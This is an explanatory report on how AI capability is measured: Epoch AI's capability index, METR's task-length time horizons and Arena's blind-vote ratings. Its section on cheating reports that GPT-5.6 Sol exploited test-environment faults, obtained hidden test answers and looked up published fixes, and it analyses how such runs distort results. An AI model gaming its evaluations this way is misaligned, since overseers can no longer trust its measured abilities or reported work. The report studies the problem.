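The method comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed for educational testing. Suppose one student gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one. The marks alone don't show who is better. But if other students took both exams, an examiner can use those students' marks to compare the exams' difficulty and adjust for it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. Each model has a capability C, which is its ECI value. Each benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale and a slope a. The formula is:

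expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100% for more capable models and falling towards 0% for less capable ones. The curve has a steep slope if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, since a model that can solve one of them can probably solve most of the others. If the tasks range from easy to very hard, scores rise more gradually.

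WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty near 145. A model 8 points above that difficulty should score 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × 8)), or about 65%, on WeirdML and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × 8)), or about 84%, on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models near 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

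### How overlap links models

The following invented scores show how the links work. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 140.

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 140.0 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 153.9 |
| C | Not tested | 50% | 167.7 |

Model A scored 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 140. For any other score *p*, rearranging the formula gives C = D + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/a. Model B scored 80% on the same benchmark, which puts its capability at 140 + ln(4)/0.1, or 153.9. B scored only 20% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 13.9 points above B's capability, at 167.7. Model C scored 50% on the harder benchmark, so its capability is also 167.7, almost 28 points above A's, although A and C never took the same test. The formula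 also predicts the missing scores, about 6% for A on the harder benchmark and 94% for C on the easier one.

This comparison depends entirely on model B. Suppose B had memorized some answers to the easier benchmark and would otherwise have scored 70%. Its capability would then be 148.5, and C's would fall to 162.3. B's contamination would have exaggerated the gap between two other models by more than 5 points. A scale with many overlapping results is less vulnerable to this, because each score has less influence on the estimates.

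Epoch AI's data for three mathematics tests show the same kind of chain. Llama 2-70B, a model from 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K but only 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test. GPT-5 scored 87% on that test and 25% on the original FrontierMath problems. Each later test can measure models for which the previous one is too easy, so the scale can continue after one test saturates.

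### How the current version works

The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from scores on 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some of these benchmarks itself, takes other scores from public leaderboards, and uses developers' own figures for a group of mostly older benchmarks.

The ECI first rescales multiple-choice scores so that blind guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60%. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different effort levels or hosting companies, the ECI uses only the highest, so it reflects the model's best performance.

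The fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best estimate. It uses only the scores, not release dates, developers or computing power. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, with the noise set to shrink near the top and bottom of the score range. For example, if scores on a benchmark typically miss the curve by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, they should miss it by about 6 points when the expected score is 90%.

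The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two anchors by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is above GPT-5 by half the distance between those two models.

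Each published value is the average of the plausible values, and its 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. The anchors have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Other models' values can change when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested those models, because a new score can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark they took.

The first version of the scale used simpler statistics. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

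The scale has been stable. With the two anchors, the earlier value for OpenAI's o3, 2.51, converts to 146.7, and its September 2026 value was 147.1. The earlier value for Claude 3 Opus, 1.67, converts to 126.7, and its September value was 126.5. The later data include many of the same test results, so this agreement is better evidence that the method is consistent than that its values are right.

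The paper's error bars were harder to interpret because they showed how far a model's value could move before the total error rose by 5%, a threshold that doesn't correspond to any particular probability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare two models directly among the reasons for the change. The standard procedure generates 4,000 plausible versions of the whole scale, so one can count how often model A comes out above model B.

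Google DeepMind paid for the original research, and two of the paper's five authors worked there. Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the index is an independent product. The index's code is public, so outsiders can check the calculation for signs of favouritism, though they can't repeat the tests that use private questions.

### Which models get a value

A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, after rescaling, to be included in the fit. Scores outside that range provide little information because the curve is nearly flat there. On ARC-AGI, for example, the formula predicts about 98% for a model at 165 and almost 100% for one at 175, so ordinary noise would hide a very large difference in capability. Once a model qualifies, the fit uses all of its scores, including those outside the range.

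This rule keeps out most models that outsiders can't test. In August 2026 nobody outside Anthropic could run Model 2, so no leaderboard could list it. Publishing a few impressive results wouldn't have qualified it, because most of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI accepts developers' figures, which include MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, are now so easy that a frontier model would score above 0.9. The values published from 1 September 2026 data include Claude Fable 5 but not Model 2, Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

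The model with the highest ECI value is therefore the most capable only among those with enough usable test results, and a more capable model may not have an ECI value. A developer can build a similar scale from its own results, as Anthropic does, but outsiders then have to trust the scores that go into it.

A model with restricted access can still get a value. Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Carbon while only a few cyber defenders could use it, and a developer could give the same early access to enough other testers to produce a value. Epoch AI also has a separate Cyber ECI, which uses many cybersecurity tests that the general index leaves out. Some models get a value there even if they have too few results for a general one. That may be why Mythos Preview appears in the cybersecurity comparison described earlier but not in the general data from September.

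The minimum of four scores could also exclude a model that anyone can use. A new model that scored above 0.9 on almost every benchmark would have too few informative scores, however many people had tested it. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. But Ho and colleagues point out that when almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the data don't show where the steep part of the curve begins, and the fit probably overestimates the benchmark's difficulty.

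### The models at the top

The most recent full set of values with intervals comes from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The table shows the four highest values and two others for comparison.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
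| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |

These intervals come from an older procedure that recalculated the scale 500 times on resampled data, so the Bayesian version may give somewhat different ones. The top models have also changed since then. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the time Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, those two models had taken the top two places.

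In September, Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.4 points, less than a quarter of the width of either model's interval. Near the middle of the curve, a gap of that size corresponds to about 3 percentage points on a benchmark like WeirdML and 7 on one like ARC-AGI. The order of the top four models could easily be wrong.

Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ in capability. Part of the uncertainty is about how far the top end of the scale is from the anchors. If the hardest benchmarks are harder than estimated, all the leading models' scores rise together and their order stays the same. Intervals are narrower near the anchors. GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for Fable 5. Deciding which of two close models is more capable requires comparing them directly, which the Bayesian version makes possible.

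The size of the gap between two models' scores is harder to interpret than their order. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, every 10-point rise multiplies the ratio of points the model is expected to earn to points it is expected to miss by about 2.2, wherever the model starts.

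*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps. It compares them to IQ points, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. This is a good objection to treating ECI points as equal units, because a differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well while spreading the best models further apart or squeezing them together. It would probably change their order much less, so the index is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much faster progress was in one period than in another, or how many months one developer is behind.

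The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Unlike the Intelligence Index, it has no hand-set weights, but adding ten coding tests would still shift its scores towards coding ability. Models trained specifically for popular benchmarks can also get scores that are too high. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

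### One ability or several?

The formula gives each model one capability number that applies to every kind of task. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, and say they chose this version mainly because it was the simplest.

Different benchmarks rank the same models in largely similar orders. Epoch AI measured this similarity with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

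Some of this agreement is trivial, because the data mix old and new models. A 2025 model will beat one from 2019 at almost anything, so any two tests will tend to rank them in the same order. The correlations could be much lower among models of the same generation, and those are the correlations that matter to people choosing between this month's leading models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for what remains after removing general capability. This method finds the combinations of benchmarks that explain the most variation between models. The first combination gave fairly similar positive weights to many tests and explained about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but comparatively weak at vision and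 very hard mathematics.

A colleague who saw the list of benchmarks recognized the pattern as "Claude". Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this second dimension, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest. The analysis filled many gaps in the data with estimates, so the exact weights are uncertain. But the original paper had found a similar pattern in its prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

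A frontier model that leads another overall can trail it in a particular field. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the general ECI but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version, which means that it does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170.

An August 2026 extension of the index replaces the single capability with four abilities, which each benchmark draws on in different proportions. The four roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. One reason to use more than one scale is that a single scale can't rank both people and models correctly on both ARC-AGI and GPQA. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show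 the opposite pattern.

The four-axis version predicts missing scores better than a single scale does, but it needs a lot of data, and only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation settled on different axes. The runs agreed on the axes only with added assumptions, such as that human experts do at least as well as other people and that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, 4 of 10 runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. There is good evidence that models have more than one ability, but much weaker evidence for exactly these four.

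In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test with more complete data, giving 65 models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They repeatedly set aside ten models and tried to predict those models' scores on 112 tasks from their answers to a few questions from other tasks. A program chose each of these questions based on how the model being tested had answered the earlier ones. The statistical model used for the predictions included one general ability that affected answers to every question and three more specific abilities.

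After 16 questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 questions by less than 6. A version with a single ability was less accurate, except on small sets of questions chosen in advance, where the two did about equally well. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the general ability, and the specific ones improve the predictions further.

Sixteen questions still can't settle which frontier model is best, because the average error of almost 7 points is larger than most of the gaps between leading models. The tasks were new only to the ten models set aside. The calculation already had the other 55 models' answers to them, so the method couldn't predict scores on a benchmark that no model had taken. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models, which include all of today's leading models, out of their main analysis, though a preliminary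 check suggested that the results apply to them too.

Scores on different tests may rise together because models have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or because developers work separately on each skill that customers want and improve them all at about the same time. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" views. It treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

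The two explanations imply similar results on existing benchmarks but different results on tasks that no benchmark covers. If the deep view is right, a model with a higher ECI should usually be better at those tasks too, whereas under the contingent view it may be better only where its developer has done the relevant training. Buyers whose work is unlike any benchmark should therefore try the models on that work, even when one has a clear lead on the index. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for its employees, including the two at the top of the ECI.

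## What does measuring by task length add?

Measuring by task length expresses a model's capability in human working time, a unit people can picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which testers predict the model will succeed half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra had one of about a working week in November 2026. The measure shows progress over years well, but it can't reliably rank the newest models because testers have few tasks long enough to challenge them.

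The research group METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR's chart of horizons against release dates soon became famous. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### From timing people to fitting a curve

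METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, and typically about four of them attempt each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the length would be √(1 × 4), or two hours.

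METR then runs the model six times on each task, with limits on its time and tokens. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look at any runs that may involve cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula, where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

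ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, but with task length instead of benchmark difficulty. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The ECI must estimate difficulty from the models' own scores, so its results are in abstract points. METR measures difficulty by how long people take to complete a task, so its results are in minutes and hours, but it can use only tasks for which it knows that time.

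Suppose a model attempts five tasks, six times each:

| Task length | Successful runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 of 6 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 5 of 6 | 87% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 6 | 13% |
| 64 hours | 0 of 6 | 2% |

With *t* in hours, the best fit is α = 1.94 and β = 0.97. At a 50% success rate, the left side of the formula is zero, so log₂(*t*) = 2 and the 50% horizon is 4 hours. At 80%, the left side is ln(4), or 1.39, so log₂(*t*) is about 0.57 and the 80% horizon is about an hour and a half. The real calculation works the same way with many more tasks, and it gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

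METR publishes both horizons but doesn't try to estimate a 99% horizon. That would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### What a horizon of four hours means

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go.

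The 50% is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When they grouped the runs by model and task, 83% of the groups consisted entirely of successes or entirely of failures, compared with the 60% or so expected if the runs were independent. Retrying a task that a model has failed may therefore not help much.

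A model with an eight-hour horizon cannot replace an employee who works eight hours a day. The people METR times start with no background on the project, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project might finish much sooner. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score, and METR's tasks cover only a few technical fields. METR also doesn't count a long list of short jobs as a long task, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

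The horizon also depends on how the model is allowed to work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on a different set of tasks without letting it write out its reasoning first, and found a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. That is a tiny fraction of its horizon on METR's tasks, where models can reason and use tools.

### Too few long tasks

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection of tasks from 170 to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the others.

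This was soon too little. A time horizon is the point where success falls to 50%, so testers need tasks on both sides of it. When a model solves nearly everything, the data hardly show where its success rate begins to fall. The 95% intervals for the later models are therefore very wide:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
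| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates, made before it corrected a fitting mistake in March. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra works at METR but doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the tests had so few long tasks and many of their human completion times were guesses.

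An early version of Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure in May. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's description of the result as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". METR also added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The table is strong evidence of long-term progress. GPT-4's whole interval is under seven minutes, while the intervals of the last two models begin above five hours. But those two intervals overlap almost completely, so the data can't establish whether early Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at this kind of work.

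### When a model cheats

METR ran into another problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

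Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on what the tester does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Cheating can also raise an ordinary benchmark score, as when Sol looked up published fixes on SWE-bench Pro, but only up to 100%. A time horizon has no upper limit, and a few long tasks can determine it.

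The five invented tasks above show how this happens. Suppose a stronger model gets six runs at each task and succeeds in 6, 6, 5, 3 and 3 of them, from the shortest task to the longest, but cheats in all three successes on the 64-hour task. Its horizon is about 35 hours if those three runs, out of 30 in total, count as successes, and about 13 hours if they count as failures.

METR didn't consider any of its three estimates for Sol a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do and puts the time horizon far beyond the range the tasks can measure. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

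Counting attempts that involve cheating as failures is the most sensible rule for a customer, since software that only appears to work is of little use. It may still underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The rule also relies on reviewers catching the cheating, because any attempts they miss count as successes. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different cheating rates from the same model.

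Instead, METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The time horizon was supposed to make such judgements easier, but here METR had to use other benchmarks to interpret it. OpenAI reviewed METR's text before publication.

### Objections to the human times and the curve

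METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Where it timed people, it ignored failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to test how much these choices matter. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

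The estimated time for horizons to double was much less sensitive, moving by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that makes every task seem twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the ratios between models. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to better experts, which would affect the trend by making the long tasks look shorter than they should.

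METR acknowledges that its task lengths are imperfect, but it thinks they are probably longer, not shorter, than the time an expert would need in their normal job, because the people it times lack the background that professionals have in their own work.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, object to METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. In METR's data, however, tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are all roughly equally hard for AI. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. When they fitted a more flexible curve, some of the models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes got new estimates outside METR's original 95% intervals.

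METR had already tried flexible curves, but they didn't predict results better than its simple ones. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve for each model, whereas they used one shape for all models. On tasks left out of the fit, their version on average predicted success better than the simple curve on all 12 of their measures. That is good evidence for the correction, but it mostly affects older models, because today's best models are well past the flat stretch. There could be another flat stretch among longer tasks, which would matter for today's best models, but nobody has enough data there to see it.

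The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger collection in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance. It also changed harness, but that had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, o3's estimate fell from 94 to 78 minutes with the new harness and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, both well within the margins of error.

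### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while much real work has neither. METR agrees with this objection, and its own studies support it. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Developers also train their models on work that resembles METR's tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success, which is easiest to arrange when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A model's horizon could therefore grow faster than its ability at other kinds of work, even if its developer has never seen METR's tasks. To reduce the risk of leaks, METR keeps tasks private and, when it tests open-weight models, uses only hosting companies that don't retain the data. These precautions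 don't stop developers from training on similar work.

METR's main answer is a follow-up study of other fields. It found similar exponential growth from different starting levels, so the growth isn't limited to METR's software tasks. The study doesn't settle how fast models improve at work that can't be scored automatically.

Companies' records of their own work suggest that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks that models can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the chart with internal data from Google and from OpenAI, which had just published its data in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Naam found that the length of real tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates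 extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Those ratios are rough. The models' scores on METR's tasks are Naam's estimates from ECI values, not METR's measurements, and the companies may judge human time differently. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain easily, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

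### The November 2026 update

METR stopped adding models to the old chart after Mythos Preview in May. In the autumn, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 20 November METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

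On these tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, as Faisal reported from The Information. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longer tasks let METR measure well past its old 16-hour limit, but most of the figures for how long they take people are estimates, probably because timing four experts on one week-long task would take about 160 hours of paid work. The new horizons therefore depend even more on expert guesses than the old ones did.

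METR also added tasks that require judgement, which address the objection about clean tasks more directly. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

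Models are improving at tasks that require judgement, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Only a few judgement tasks exist so far, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

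## What do users' blind votes show?

Users' blind votes show which answers people prefer on everyday prompts when they don't know which model wrote each answer. They are weaker evidence of correctness, because voters often miss errors. They are also weaker evidence of how well models do long agent work, which nobody can judge from a single reply. The best-known voting site is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth, but the gap was so small that Carbon should win only about 54% of their head-to-head votes.

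### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a "battle" on the site works. A visitor writes a prompt and gets two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. Arena chooses the models and hides their names until after the vote. It removes conversations in which a visitor asks a model its name, because the vote would no longer be blind. These conversations account for less than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

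A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model a rating *R* and predicts:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%. The ratings are those that best fit all the votes together, so they can be used to compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A's rating is 200 points above C's, and A should beat C about 76% of the time. This assumes that people's preferences rank the models in a single order. If people prefer A for poems and C for code, the actual result will depend on what they ask.

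Like the Elo ratings that Artificial Analysis bases on AI judges' choices, these ratings are only relative.

### Small leads and tied ranks

Arena (2026) gave these ratings on 22 November, based on 9.2 million votes for 427 models. The last column applies the formula above.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Carbon's expected share of votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | – |
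| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,512 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 53% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 54% |

Even the model in 15th place should win about 45% of its votes against Carbon. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra came within a point of first place on the Intelligence Index in October.

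Ratings also have a margin of error. For a model that wins about half of its *n* votes, the standard error is roughly 347/√*n* points, so 5,000 votes give a 95% interval of about ±10 points. Published intervals are similar. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* (2026), a March copy of the leaderboard, lists ±9 for a model with 4,965 votes and ±3 for one with 103,000. Two models seven points apart, like Carbon and Argon, would need about 9,500 votes in direct battles for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

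Arena therefore also publishes a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. On a small leaderboard in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the top model had only 179 votes and an interval of ±47, so its true rank could have been from 1 to 38. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, to balance the influence of old and new models. This widened the intervals and produced more ties.

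### Correcting for style

People may vote for an answer because it is longer or has neater headings, even if the content is no better. Arena's style correction adds terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation for differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. These differences vary from battle to battle, so Arena can estimate their effect on votes separately from the effect of which models are competing.

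Suppose model A wins 57% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to a lead of 49 points. If A's answers are usually longer, and the extra length alone would give A 54% of the votes if the models were otherwise equal, then length accounts for 28 of those points and the corrected lead is 21.

The style correction can go too far if an answer is longer because it includes something the user needed. It also misses qualities that are hard to count, such as flattery or a confident tone. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on web search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to the uncorrected calculation for search while it studied the difference.

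Arena has corrected for other voter habits in the same way. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same developer as the earlier replies had an advantage, so Arena added a term for each effect.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. According to *Arena (AI platform)*, Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena, but the version listed there differed from the one the public could download. Arena's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

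In the November 2026 ratings, the released version of Maverick ranks 260th, below Gemini 2.0 Flash (217th) and every listed version of GPT-4o. The votes for the customized version may have been honest, but people couldn't download that version.

After Claude Fable 5 returned with stricter filters in July 2026, Arena recalculated its scores on four leaderboards using only votes since its return.

### Picking the best of several variants

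Meta had tried many other variants before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main Arena site between January and March 2025. Developers could see every variant's score but didn't have to publish them all, so they could release the best variant and withdraw the rest.

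This inflates ratings even if all the variants are equally good, because the one with the highest score has usually been lucky. With normally distributed errors, the best of 10 equal variants scores on average 1.54 standard errors above its true rating, and the best of 27 about 2 standard errors above. The standard error formula above then gives these average gains from luck alone:

| Variants tested | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
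|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain can be genuine. If the true ratings of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 11 points, about the same as the error from 1,000 votes, the best score would be about 31 points above the average variant. Half of that gain would come from picking a better variant and half from luck.

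Singh and colleagues reported larger effects from their simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Testing more variants can't reduce the expected highest score, so the two figures must rest on different assumptions.

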